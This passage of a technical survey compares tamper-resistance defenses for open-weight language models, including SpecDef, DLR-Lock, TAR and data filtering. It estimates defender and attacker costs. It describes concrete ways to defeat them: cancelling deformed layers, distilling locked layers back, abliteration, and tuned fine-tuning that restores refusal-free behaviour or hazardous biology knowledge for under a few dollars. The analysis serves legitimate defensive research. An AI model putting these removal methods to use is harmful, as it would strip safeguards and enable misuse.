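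Three optimizers that account for curvature (Sophia, Muon and AdaHessian) didn't get around SpecDef either. Muon did best, but all its runs broke down at α = 100,000.

An earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, presented the method as a lock on all further training. It compared the method to digital rights management, where the law forbids people to break a technical lock. The comparison may be apt, because the method holds only if nobody tries very hard to break it.

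### The theorem on its limits

The 2026 paper's negative result has two parts. The first says that a developer who wants to make curvature arbitrarily large, while keeping the model's outputs the same, has to do it through the weight matrices. The proof assumes that:

- the inputs have a limited size;
- the activation functions, which sit between the weight matrices, don't amplify their inputs much, and their first two derivatives are similarly limited;
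- the network passes data forward through a series of layers.

These are mild assumptions for a language model. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to attention and normalization layers under further technical conditions. The argument is by contradiction. Curvature is built from products of the data, the derivatives of the activation functions and the weights, so if the data and derivatives are bounded, curvature can grow without bound only if the weights do.

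The second part concerns the cost of reversing this. Let M be the largest singular value in a network with n layers:

- with at most (k − 1) × n extra layers, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value from M to M^(1/k)

A series of k layers can share a large stretch. A factor of 1 million can be split into two factors of 1,000, three of 100 or six of 10. Once each factor is small enough, training works at normal learning rates again, but on a model that is k times as large.

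This changes how the attacker's cost grows. If training can tolerate a stretch of t in each layer, the attacker needs

- k ≈ log M / log t

A developer who squares M only doubles k. Under the step formulas, raising α from 1,000 to 1 million multiplied the attacker's work by at least 30. For an informed attacker, the same increase roughly doubles the size of the model.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the compute an attacker needs, and the true minimum may be much lower. For SpecDef as published it is lower, since Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognizes the inserted layers can cancel the change directly. Sakamoto and colleagues make the same point about all defenses built on known symmetries of the weights, and say that reversing them takes almost no compute. A developer could try to disguise the change, but Rosati and colleagues didn't attempt this because their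 theorem applies to disguised versions too.

### The measured budget

Rosati and colleagues deformed a single layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and counted how many extra layers an attacker needed to reach 60 percent on the biology questions.

| α | Extra layers needed | Share of α in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 316 |
| 1 million | 2 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 178 |

At the two larger values of α, attacks that used one layer fewer failed. Each layer's share in those attacks was 1,000, so the largest stretch the model could tolerate in a layer was evidently between about 300 and 1,000. The attacker needed two more layers when α increased ten-thousandfold, from 100,000 to 1 billion.

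A model is harder to restore when every layer is deformed, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply together. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, which normally stops refusing within 10 fine-tuning steps. SpecDef increased the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Undoing the defense required increasing the parameter count further, by about 4 times at α = 100,000, 6 times at α = 1 million and 10 times at α = 10 million.

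One of the enlarged models had 4.99 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the original. The paper seems to link this parameter count to the tenfold increase, but it fits the sixfold one better. The enlarged model needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6, and 7.5 seconds per step instead of 2.7. If 10 steps were still enough to remove the refusals, the attack would take 75 seconds and cost about 6 cents.

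Memory could be a more serious obstacle on a large model. If a 70-billion-parameter model also grew fourteenfold, it would have almost a trillion parameters, and at 16 bits each the weights alone would take up about 2 terabytes. Few individuals can access hardware that can train a model of that size. However, nobody has tested a fully deformed large model, and this obstacle matters only if the attacker can't find an easier way to reverse the change.

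### One defense, very different ratios

The same 15-second edit can therefore look extremely strong or useless, depending on what the attacker knows. The estimates below start from the 9-second attack on the Llama model, assume α = 1 million, and apply the fourteenfold growth from SmolLM2.

| Attacker | Attacker cost multiplier | D/A |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the more cautious step formula | 1,000 | 0.002 |
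| Knows the theorem but can't locate the change | 14 | 0.1 |
| Recognizes the change and cancels it | about 1 | 1.7 |

The last row matters most because it describes the cheapest attack. Its D/A ratio of 1.7 is still among the lowest for any defense, but only because the developer spent one cent. The defense adds almost nothing to the attacker's cost. The multiplier reveals this failure only when measured against an attacker who knows how the defense works. Against the uninformed attackers in the experiments, SpecDef's protection seemed to have no upper limit.

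In settings without an attacker, which Rosati and colleagues call safety rather than security, SpecDef could stop a company from accidentally weakening a model's refusals while training it on something else. But it is an odd choice for this purpose, because the company would have to give up fine-tuning altogether.

The effectiveness of other defenses also depends on what the attacker knows, though less so. Rosati and colleagues attacked ten earlier defenses at several learning rates and counted the steps needed to reach 60 percent on the biology questions. The results for four of them and for an unprotected Llama model are below.

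| Defense | Lowest learning rate tried | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 steps | 10 steps |
| RMU | not reached in 510 | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | not reached in 510 | 30 steps |
| TAR | not reached in 510 | 66 steps |
| *Deep Ignorance*, Strong filter | not reached in 510 | 126 steps |

A researcher who tried only the lowest rate could have reported that all four defenses survived. Trying five rates for 510 steps each takes less than 20 GPU-minutes, or about $1. At the best rates, TAR multiplies the attacker's steps by 6.6 and RMU by 2.3. (The filtered model has a different architecture and training history, so the unprotected Llama model is not a fair baseline for it.)

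None of these defenses had unusually large singular values, so they don't resist training the way SpecDef does. The paper is inconsistent about whether its theorem covers them. The main text says any method designed to maximize training time is subject to the same attack, while an appendix says the framework doesn't rule these methods out as a class.

The faster attacks also worsen two earlier ratios. If this copy of TAR took as much training as the original, then counted in training examples:

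- D/A ≈ (60,000 × 64) / (66 × 6) ≈ 9,700

The previous minimum was 120. For the Strong filter, 126 steps take about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs at 150 tokens per question, so D/A is about 2,800 if D is the estimated compute for building the blocklist. After those steps, the filtered model scored 62 percent on 255 held-out questions, while an unfiltered model scores about 53 percent before any fine-tuning. This makes it more likely that a short attack can bring a filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level on this test, though part of the gain may again come from practice at the test.

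## Replacing layers so that training costs more than running the model: DLR-Lock

An informed attacker can cancel spectral deformation because it only rescales layers that are still in the model. With DLR-Lock (deep low-rank residual locking), Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple instead replace some of the original layers with new ones that give nearly the same outputs but take more resources to train. No simple calculation turns the new layers back into the old ones, so an attacker must either train the model with the new layers in place or train ordinary layers to replace them.

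### The locks they rejected

Sakamoto and colleagues sort other ways of locking a model into three families and find a basic problem with each.

Symmetry-based locks change the weights without changing the outputs, for example by dividing one layer by 100 and multiplying the next by 100. Like spectral deformation, they are easy for an informed attacker to reverse.

Barrier-based locks insert a component that makes gradients explode or vanish during backpropagation. A hand-made barrier is easy to remove, so the developer has to train one that blends into the model. But training tends to produce smooth components that let gradients through, and a hidden barrier strong enough to block gradients also makes it harder to preserve the model's quality.

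Penalty-based locks use training to search for weights that are hard to train. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. They trained the network to move far from its original weights or to have a sharply curved loss, while keeping its outputs the same. No run achieved either goal without changing the outputs. Suitable weights exist, since the rescaling trick produces them exactly, but gradient descent did not find them.

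A different kind of lock relies on a secret key. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) concentrate a model's learning in a sparse subset of its weights during pretraining and keep the list of those weights secret. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without the list updates the wrong mixture of weights. Sakamoto and colleagues object that attackers might be able to infer the list from statistics such as the size of each weight. They add that both the locked and unlocked models scored close to chance on some tests, which makes it hard to tell whether the lock did any damage.

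### Cheap to run, expensive to train

When a model runs, the computer can discard each layer's inputs once it has calculated the layer's outputs. Training also needs a backward pass, which starts from the error at the output and calculates how each weight should change. Suppose a model computes y = b × (a × x). The effect on y of a small change in b depends on a × x, so training has to keep that value until the backward pass reaches b.

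A long chain of thin layers therefore needs little memory to run and a great deal to train. DLR-Lock puts such a chain in place of each MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a language model's block that processes each token separately. Each thin layer makes a small correction to the values passing through it:

- new values = old values + α × U × σ(V × normalized old values)

In Qwen3-0.6B, the model used for the main experiments, V compresses 1,024 values to 32, σ applies a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to 1,024. The scale α is learned. One thin layer has about 66,600 parameters and the original MLP has 9.4 million, so a chain of 141 thin layers has about as many parameters as the MLP. The chain also takes about the same number of FLOPs to run.

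Training has to store at least 1,024 values per token for every thin layer in all 28 blocks. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, these values take about 70 gigabytes, and with everything else added, training ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100.

An informed attacker can get around this memory barrier, the most original part of the design, with a standard technique that discards the values and recalculates them during the backward pass. With recalculation, peak memory fell to 31.8 gigabytes, less than the 37.6 gigabytes that the unlocked model used without it. The second forward pass increases the arithmetic by about a third, from the usual six FLOPs per parameter and token to eight.

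### Installing the new layers

The developer installs the chains by distillation, in two phases.

1. Each chain trains separately to copy the outputs of the MLP it will replace. This takes 500,000 steps of 4,096 tokens.
2. With all the chains in place, the whole model trains to match the original's probabilities for the 1,000 likeliest next tokens. Only the chains change. This takes 100,000 steps of 8,192 tokens.

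The second phase is necessary because small copying errors accumulate from block to block. Perplexity on the Wikipedia text of WikiText-103 was 182 after the first phase and 23.4 after the second, compared with 21.5 for the original model. Skipping the first phase gave worse results at every compute budget, so Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that DLR-Lock works only when added to a finished model.

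In the second phase the developer is training the model they are locking, and so pays the same penalty as an attacker.

### The locking factor

The term "model locking" comes from the workshop paper on spectral deformation by Rosati and colleagues. Sakamoto and colleagues give it a formal definition with two conditions:

- quality: loss of locked model < loss of original + ε, on every task
- cost: compute to reach performance p from the locked model > κ × compute to reach p from the original, for every task and every p

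The tolerance ε is the loss of quality the developer will accept. The locking factor κ is the multiplier on the resources an attacker needs, measured in FLOPs, GPU-hours or elapsed time. It has to hold for every task and against the most efficient possible attack, so experiments can only give an upper bound on κ.

The definition sets no limit on the developer's compute, a one-time expense spread over every use of the model.

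### A ratio between 6.4 and 109

To measure resistance, Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on WikiText-103. Each run took 5,000 steps, or 41 million tokens, and they tried several learning rates with three random seeds. The locked model's best loss was 2.50 and the unlocked model's was 2.34. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the unlocked model to reach 2.50.

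- FLOP ratio at equal quality = 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4

The same comparison gives 109 in GPU-hours. FLOP counts don't reflect that a GPU handles many small operations in a row much less efficiently than a few large ones. With ordinary, unoptimized software, one training step took 0.22 seconds on the unlocked model and 5.33 seconds on the locked one. Part of this slowdown comes from the forward pass, and better software can remove most of that part, so Sakamoto and colleagues treat 109 as an upper limit and 6.4 as a lower limit.

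An attacker can also speed up training by compiling the code, which combines many small operations. The first version of the paper concluded that attackers could not benefit from this, because it found that compiling sped up running a chain but slowed down its backward pass. In the October 2026 revision, however, compiling cut the locked model's full training step from 5.33 seconds to 1.00. The unlocked model's step took 0.19 seconds, so the locked model's step was still 5.3 times as long.

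- GPU-hour ratio with compiled code ≈ 4.8 × 5.3 ≈ 25

The 5,000-step run on the locked model would take 83 minutes and cost $4.20 at $3 per GPU-hour. The unlocked model would reach the same loss in just over three minutes, for 16 cents.

The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best loss, so the figure of 6.4 is too low for an attacker who needs to match that loss. Two variations on the attack did no better. Keeping the learning rate constant left a gap of about the same size, and LoRA ended at a loss of 2.64.

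### What makes the locked model learn slowly

Sakamoto and colleagues locked a 1.7-billion-parameter model with chains of different lengths, from 142 layers down to a single wide layer. All the versions leveled off at about the same loss, clearly above the unlocked model's. Longer chains made each step slower, but the model learned no less from a given number of tokens, so the factor of 4.8 doesn't come from the long chains.

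Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the mismatch between the new layers and the ones the model was pretrained with. The distilled layers may instead have lost something useful, since they were trained on far less text than the originals. Distilling an MLP into a fresh MLP of the same kind and then fine-tuning the model would help distinguish the two explanations. If the second is right, an attacker who rebuilds ordinary layers by distillation might still get a model that learns somewhat slowly.

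The effect also varies widely by task. Sakamoto and colleagues trained models from scratch and locked them using the same text, to avoid a mismatch between Qwen's training data and their own. For the largest of these models, with 8 billion parameters, the table gives the locked model's requirement divided by the unlocked model's.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | GPU time, unoptimized |
|---|---|---|
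| Wikipedia articles | 2.4 | 40 |
| Harmful answers | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.6 | 28.0 |
| Computer code | 1.6 | 26.6 |
| Following instructions | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.9 | 14.7 |

(For harmful answers and instructions, the GPU times compare each model at its own lowest loss, which was slightly worse for the locked model.)

On sentiment classification (labeling a sentence as positive or negative), the locked model needed slightly fewer steps than the unlocked one. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already computes nearly everything the task requires, so fine-tuning barely has to change the new layers. Since the locking factor has to hold for every task, this result limits it to about 1.3 in FLOPs, almost all of it from recalculation.

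For harmful answers, the FLOP ratio is about 2.5. TamperBench's 40-trial search against an 8-billion-parameter model costs at most $175. That would rise to about $440 at this ratio, or to about $3,000 at the unoptimized GPU-time ratio. A determined attacker could still afford either amount. The experiment measured only how well the model predicted harmful text written by others. Sakamoto and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the model's own answers become more harmful.

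Someone who only wants to stop the model refusing may not have to train it. Abliteration removes refusals using forward passes, which DLR-Lock is designed to allow without adding much compute. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest combining DLR-Lock with safeguards that change the model's internal representations, but such a safeguard would have to stop abliteration by itself.

### Locking once, unlocking once

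The reported steps give the developer's budget for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Phase | Steps | FLOPs per step | Total FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying each MLP separately | 500,000 | 6.5 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Matching the whole model's outputs | 100,000 | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total | | | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ |

At 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, this takes 17 GPU-hours and costs $52. The count excludes running the original model as the teacher, because the developer can save its outputs.

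An attacker who fine-tunes the locked model directly for the full 5,000 steps uses about 2.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

- D/A for one fine-tuning run ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁸ / 2.0 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 31

The attacker can instead distill the new layers back into ordinary MLPs. This means running the locked model but not training it, so none of the lock's mechanisms slow the attacker down. In the cheapest successful test, distillation took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about 21 GPU-hours and $63.

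- D/A for rebuilding the layers ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁸ / 7.5 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 0.8

"Successful" here means reaching the best range of perplexity in the experiment. The rebuilt models were still improving when the tests ended, so a complete recovery would take more compute and lower the ratio. Measured GPU time is less favorable to the developer, since by the compiled step times the second locking phase alone takes about 28 GPU-hours and the attacker's whole job takes about 25. By either measure, the two sides use similar amounts of compute, which is rare among these defenses.

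Sakamoto and colleagues say rebuilding takes about a fifth of the compute of a compute-optimal pretraining run for a model this size. Developers usually train small models for much longer than is compute-optimal. The team's own 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on 140 billion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and rebuilding would take 1.5 percent of that.

The attacker in this test also had the text collection the developer had used for locking. When the attacker instead used other web text and about four times the compute, the rebuilt model's perplexity was 15.7 or 16.1, depending on how clean the text was, compared with 15.2 for the original collection. So not having the developer's data makes the attack less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

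### Which attacker would bother

Rebuilding takes about 50 times as much compute as an ordinary 5,000-step fine-tuning run, so a rational attacker's choice depends on their budget and plans. For Qwen3-0.6B, this choice falls into three ranges.

- *Below about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.* The attacker can't afford to rebuild the layers and has to fine-tune the locked model, paying the extra cost for each new task. The poorest attackers, who could only just have afforded to fine-tune the unlocked model, can't do even that.
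- *Between that and the cost of pretraining.* The attacker can rebuild the layers once and then fine-tune at roughly the normal price. With a saving of about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per task, this pays off after about 45 tasks.
- *At or above the cost of pretraining.* The attacker can distill a fresh model, which no lock prevents.

The middle range matters most for an open-weight model, because the 45 tasks can be spread across different people. Anyone who spends the $63 can publish the unlocked copy for others to start from.

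The costs of locking a model and of rebuilding its layers should both grow with model size. Locking an 8-billion-parameter model with the same number of tokens would cost around $700, and rebuilding its layers would presumably cost about as much. This would be better for the defender than filtering, where an attack stays cheap as models grow. But Sakamoto and colleagues tested rebuilding at only one model size, and never tried rebuilding just some of the blocks.

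### What the lock does to the model

The same number of distillation tokens did much more damage to the larger Qwen model.

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B, original → locked | Qwen3-8B, original → locked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.3% → 36.8% | 73.0% → 58.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 33.7% → 29.0% | 56.7% → 49.7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 47.3% → 43.5% | 74.9% → 70.1% |
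| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 63.8% → 63.8% | 86.6% → 83.5% |

A 15-point drop on MMLU is more than TAR caused, and would rule out most commercial releases. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the locking text and Qwen's own training data, and to a token budget that didn't grow with the model. In the models they trained from scratch, where the locking text matched the training data, no benchmark score fell by more than 2.9 points. But those models scored close to guessing on MMLU even before locking, so they can't show whether matching the text would prevent the large drop in knowledge.

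More compute can repair at least some of the damage. On Qwen3-0.6B, tripling the second phase brought WikiText perplexity back to the original 21.5 and doubled the developer's compute to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. This raises D/A for the rebuilding route to about 1.6, but the extra compute improves the model's quality rather than its resistance. If an 8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as many tokens as the smaller one, in proportion to its size, locking it would cost about $9,000 instead of $700.

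The locked model is also slower to run, even though it uses about the same number of FLOPs. Sakamoto and colleagues measured how long it took to read a single prompt on Qwen3-8B, using software written for the new layers.

| Prompt length | Time, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 5.9 times |
| 1,024 tokens | 3.5 times |
| 4,096 tokens | 2.0 times |
| 32,768 tokens | 1.2 times |

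The slowdown is smaller for long prompts because the unchanged attention layers take up more of the time. These figures cover only reading the prompt. Writing an answer is probably closer to the worst case, since a model normally produces one token at a time. In the first version of the paper, a single token took about 11 times as long to pass through one replacement chain as through the original MLP, with compiled code but without the special software. Shortening the chain is an easy way to reduce the slowdown and leaves the loss gap intact, but it gives up much of the extra GPU time that training the locked model takes.

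Unlike the $52, this slowdown recurs every time someone uses the model, so spreading the cost over more uses doesn't make it any smaller.

### The cost to everyone else

DLR-Lock hinders all fine-tuning, whether or not it is harmful. A hospital adapting the model to its records would face the same slow steps and higher loss as someone training it to write malware. Sakamoto and colleagues accept this because a lock that doesn't depend on the subject of the fine-tuning also works against subjects the developer didn't think of. Unlike TAR, DLR-Lock needs only ordinary text for its training. Sakamoto and colleagues note that licenses forbid misuse but don't physically prevent it, and argue that in some cases the danger of unauthorized changes may outweigh the benefits of letting users adapt a model.

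For a popular model, those benefits are large. According to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen. If a tenth of them had each needed one 5,000-step run on a model as small as Qwen3-0.6B, locking would have added about $3.40 per run with compiled code, or roughly $50,000 in total. The users would still have ended up with worse models, and most would probably have started from a different model instead.

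## The cases side by side: does more defensive spending buy more attacker cost?

Locking a small model with DLR-Lock takes about as much compute as unlocking it. Building TAR took roughly ten thousand times as much compute as the fastest published attack on it. The difference between these ratios is partly due to the defenses themselves, and partly due to how hard anyone has tried to break them and what compute each paper counted.

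The table converts compute in the main cases to dollars, assuming that each GPU runs at 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second and costs $3 per hour. A is the cost of the cheapest known successful attack. "Over" marks a test that ended before full recovery, so the figure is a lower bound. An r marks an entry that a paper reported, and a c marks one calculated from reported steps, tokens or FLOPs.

| Defense, model size | D | A | D/A | Attacker cost multiplier | Recovery fraction | Loss of quality | Attack used knowledge of the defense |
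|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU unlearning, 8B | $13 c | $0.26 c | 50 c | missing | missing | 2 points r | no r |
| Booster, 8B | $12 c | $0.20–14 c | 0.9–60 c | missing | missing | missing | no r |
| TAR, 8B | $450 c | $0.02 c | 9,700–19,000 c | 6.6 c | missing | 13 points r | no r |
| SEAM, 7B | $1.70 c | $0.01 c | up to 280 c | about 1 c | missing | 1 point r | no r |
| Blocklist filter, 6.9B, attack with papers | $110 c | over $105 c | at most 1 c | missing | over 0.04% c | 0.5 points r | no r |
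| Same model, attack with exam questions | $110 c | $0.04 c | 2,800 c | missing | 0.00002% c | 0.5 points r | no r |
| Document filter with suppression, 1B | $21 c | $0.11 c | 200 c | 20, over filtering alone r | 0.01% c | missing | no r |
| Token removal, 1.8B | $680 c | $0.08 c | 8,500 c | 13, over RMU r | 0.002% c | slight r | no r |
| SGTM, 254M | $3–4 c | $2.30 c | 1.4–1.7 c | 7, over RMU c | 3.6% c | counted in D | no r |
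| UNDO, 100M | $4.70 c | over $0.04 c | at most 110 c | missing | over 0.4% c | up to 5% r | no r |
| UNDO, 2B | $21 c | $0.40 c | 50 c | missing | missing | 5 points r | no r |
| SpecDef, 8B | $0.01 c | $0.01 c | 1.7 c | about 1 c | missing | at most 1 point r | yes r |
| DLR-Lock, 0.6B | $52 c | $63 c | 0.8 c | 6.4, direct fine-tuning r | 1.5% c | 3.5 points r | yes r |

TAR's lower ratio in the table counts training examples, and the higher one adjusts for the attack's shorter examples. SEAM's ratio compares its training with running the 256 prompts that abliteration needs, assuming equal lengths. It excludes the time the attacker spends testing edited models. The figure for token removal could be wrong by a factor of ten. GRAM has no row because nobody continued the attacks on it to full recovery.

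Recovery means different things in different rows. For token removal and SGTM, it means predicting text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model does. For TAR, it means answering 60 percent of the biology questions correctly, and for SEAM, it means complying with harmful requests. The two rows for the blocklist filter describe the same model, but the ratio changes by a factor of at least 2,800 when the attacker trains on exam questions instead of papers and recovery means passing an exam.

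D ranges from one cent to $680, yet attacks costing less than ten cents break the two most expensive defenses, token removal and TAR. The only known successful attacks that clearly cost more than a dollar are those on SGTM and DLR-Lock. Both defenses cost the developer far less than TAR did, but they were applied to much smaller models.

### The average and the slope

The rows with the most defender compute use different methods on different models, so comparing them doesn't show whether a given method works better with more compute, which is what a developer who has chosen a method needs to know.

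D/A is an average. It gives the developer's spending per dollar of attacker cost over the whole budget. The effect of the next dollar is a separate matter, which economists measure with an elasticity, called the slope here:

- slope = percentage change in A / percentage change in D
- for large changes, slope = ln(A₂ / A₁) / ln(D₂ / D₁)

Suppose a developer doubles defensive spending D from $100 to $200, and attacker cost A rises from $1.00 to $1.50. The slope is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or about 0.58, so each one percent increase in defensive spending raises attacker cost by about 0.58 percent. The average ratio D/A worsens from 100 to 133. The second $100 added only 50 cents to attacker cost, a marginal ratio of 200, which is worse than either average.

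At a slope of 1, doubling D doubles A, so the average ratio stays the same. The ratio worsens with each doubling if the slope is below 1 and improves if it is above 1. A method with a very poor average ratio can therefore still be worth giving more compute if its slope is above 1. If TAR had a slope of 2, multiplying D by 100 would multiply A by 10,000, and its ratio of D to A would fall from 9,700 to 97.

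### What the experiments show about the slope

Almost nobody has set out to measure this. The evidence comes from experiments that varied some setting for another purpose.

| Method | What varied | Change in D | Change in A | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Simulated attacks, from 8 to 64 steps | about 8 times | Longer plateau, no figures given | Probably between 0 and 2 |
| UNDO, language | Amount of damage | about 2 to 2.7 times | Robustness from 0.5 to 1 | Cannot be judged |
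| Token removal | Model size | Grows with the model | Grows with the model | Probably between 1 and 2 |
| Filter with suppression | Model size, from 113 million to 1.03 billion | 84 times | 49 times | 0.88 |
| DLR-Lock | Length of the replacement chains | almost none | Slower steps, same number of tokens | Undefined |
| Document filter | Classifier added to the blocklist | about 16 times | No gain detected | Cannot be judged |
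| Circuit breaking | Latent adversarial training added | about 5 times per update | No clear gain against fine-tuning | About 0 |

#### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues describe the longer inner loop as trading compute for robustness, and they chose 64 steps as a balance between the two. The plateau in the attacker's loss got longer and higher with each increase, so the slope against that attack is above zero. If we assume that the version trained on 8-step attacks could withstand at least 8 steps, and that the 64-step version withstood about 500, the slope is at most roughly ln(500 / 8) / ln 8, or about 2. The plateau lengths appear only in a plot, so the slope could be anywhere in that range.

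These results are for an attack that plateaus. The fastest known attack on TAR needed 66 small steps, but it has only been tried on the version trained with the longest simulated attacks, not on the other three. More defender compute can increase the compute a slow attack needs without increasing what a fast one needs. Retraining all four versions to test this should cost about $850, and each attack costs a few cents.

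#### UNDO

In the language experiment of Lee and colleagues, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute. But they measured robustness as the share of the gap between an unlearned model and a filtered one that UNDO closes, not as attacker compute, so the linear trend doesn't imply a slope of 1.

The slope depends heavily on how robustness is converted to tokens, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1 million tokens restore the unlearned model and 100 million restore the filtered one. A model with half the robustness might need 50 million tokens, or 10 million if relearning speeds up or slows down by constant factors. Going from half to full robustness takes about twice the defender compute, so the slope is 1 if A doubles from 50 million tokens and 3.3 if it rises tenfold from 10 million. The published straight line is consistent with both slopes.

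At its strongest, UNDO is about as tamper-resistant as a model retrained on filtered data, so using more compute on the same method would add little resistance. In the arithmetic experiments, the lighter settings added almost none.

#### Token filtering and model size

The slowdown from token removal grows with model size, but it measures how little medicine the model learned and can't stand in for A.

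The relearning tests are more useful. With a fixed classifier and 20 training tokens per parameter, the cost of running the classifier grows in proportion to model size. A is the number of tokens needed for recovery times the training cost per token, which is also proportional to model size. The slope is 1 if larger models need no more tokens for recovery and higher if they need more, but it stays below 2 because recovery took a smaller share of training compute in larger models.

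A slope of 1 reached in this way is not much of an achievement. Training on each token takes more compute in a bigger model, protected or not, so A would rise just as fast if the defense did nothing. In Glarou and Jaggi's models with document filtering alone, for example, recovery took about 100,000 tokens at every size, and the attacker's compute grew only because the models did.

Their models with suppression are a better case, and provide the closest thing in this literature to a measured slope. From the smallest model to the largest, the compute spent on suppression rose 84 times and the attacker's compute rose 49 times, for a slope of 0.88. The protection also improved relative to filtering alone. The attacker needed 3 times as many tokens to overcome it on the smallest model and 20 times as many on the largest. "Nearly proportional" seems fair for the full range, though the slope between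 neighboring sizes varies from about 0.6 to 1.2. The slope is also measured across models of different sizes, and no developer trains a model ten times as large to make it harder to tamper with. Nobody has published what happens when suppression gets twice the compute on the same model.

#### Depth in DLR-Lock

Sakamoto and colleagues prove that, for an attacker who keeps every intermediate value in memory, the GPU-hours needed rise at least in proportion to the model's width divided by the width of the thin layers. For Qwen3-0.6B, that ratio is 1,024 / 32 = 32, which gives the bound up to a constant factor. Making the layers half as wide and the chain twice as long doubles the ratio, while the number of parameters stays the same and the compute for locking stays roughly the same. In theory, then, attacker compute rises with roughly no increase in defender compute, so the slope has no finite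 value.

An informed attacker can avoid this by recalculating the values instead of storing them, and longer chains then only make each step slower. Longer chains add little to D, but they also slow the model for ordinary users. Qwen3-8B with 143-layer chains took 2.35 times as long as the original model to process 1,024-token prompts in large batches, and with 17-layer chains it took 1.09 times as long.

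Results on larger models are mixed. At 1.7 billion parameters, the locked model needed 10.0 times as many tokens as the unlocked model to reach the locked model's best loss, compared with 4.8 times at 0.6 billion. The FLOP multiplier rose from 6.4 to 13.3. Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that the effect doesn't weaken with scale, but on the 8-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves, the token multiplier on Wikipedia text was only 2.4. The multiplier also depends on how much text the attacker has. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, with the same lock and the same D, the token multiplier was 3.0 for an attacker with 1 million tokens to reuse and 8.3 for one with 5 million. Each comparison uses the locked model's own best loss as its target, so the results are points on different curves and can't be used to estimate a slope.

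#### Spending that bought something else

Adding a classifier to the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* raised defender compute (D) about sixteenfold and kept more harmless documents in the training data. Models trained with and without the classifier were still resistant when the attack ended, so the experiment can't show whether it changed attacker compute (A). Latent adversarial training failed more clearly. Adding it to circuit breaking increased the compute per update about fivefold, but a little fine-tuning defeated circuit breaking with or without it.

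DLR-Lock's distillation budget is a similar case to the classifier. Sakamoto and colleagues varied the budget by more than a factor of three. Larger budgets made the locked model better at predicting ordinary text, but there is no evidence that they made it harder to unlock.

### Are attacks always orders of magnitude cheaper?

People often say that defenses take more compute than the attacks that break them, and this is true for several rows. TAR, token removal, SEAM and suppression each took the developer hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as the best attack. Even on the generous assumption that the first attacker had to run forty trials of equal compute, TAR's ratio of developer to attacker compute would be between 240 and 480.

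For defenses built into pretraining, the size of the ratio depends heavily on whether the whole training run goes on the defender's bill.

| Defense | D/A, added compute only | D/A, charging all of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 1.4–1.7 | 28 |
| Blocklist filter, attack with papers | at most 1 | at most 2,500 |
| Filter with suppression | 200 | 10,000 |
| Token removal | 8,500 | 50,000 |

The right-hand column is roughly the reciprocal of the recovery fraction (SGTM's 3.6 percent becomes 28), so it barely reflects how much compute the defense used. The figure would hardly change if a filter took ten times as much compute, or none. It is the right number only for a developer who decides to filter after training a model. The claim about orders of magnitude holds for suppression and token removal under either accounting, but for SGTM and for the blocklist filter against the long attack,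 it holds only under this one.

In other cases, both sides spend very little. SpecDef costs a cent to apply and about a cent to get past. Booster costs about $12 to train, and the attacks on it cost between 20 cents and $14. When a developer unlearns a subject just before an already planned distillation, D/A can be as low as 0.2, because unlearning takes less compute than one run of the attack. These defenses don't fit the claim, but that doesn't make them strong. SpecDef and SGTM have almost the same ratio, yet an attacker who recognizes SpecDef needs practically no extra compute, while SGTM's attacker needed 3.6 percent of the compute that trained the model.

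DLR-Lock is the counterexample. An attacker needs at least as many FLOPs to rebuild its layers as the defender needs to install them, and both have to do substantial work.

A narrower claim covers every row. At the sizes tested, the cheapest known successful attack cost less than $65.

### Biases in the published record

Most of these figures favored the defense more when first published, because a team tests only the attacks it has thought of. Tamirisa and colleagues trained their biosecurity defense against six simulated attacks, all of which updated every weight, used the same optimizer and batch size, and ran at one of two learning rates. Their 26 test attacks varied the optimizer, the data and the batch size, but nearly all used one of the same two learning rates, and they stayed fairly close to the attacks used in training.

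After publication, A can only fall and D stays the same, so the ratio can only rise. Corrected tests and then a faster attack raised TAR's ratio from at most 12 to at least 9,700. SEAM's rose from 24 to as much as 280 when somebody tried abliteration. DLR-Lock and SGTM have not had such follow-up tests. The table's results for them come from the teams that built them, so their low ratios may not hold up under further testing.

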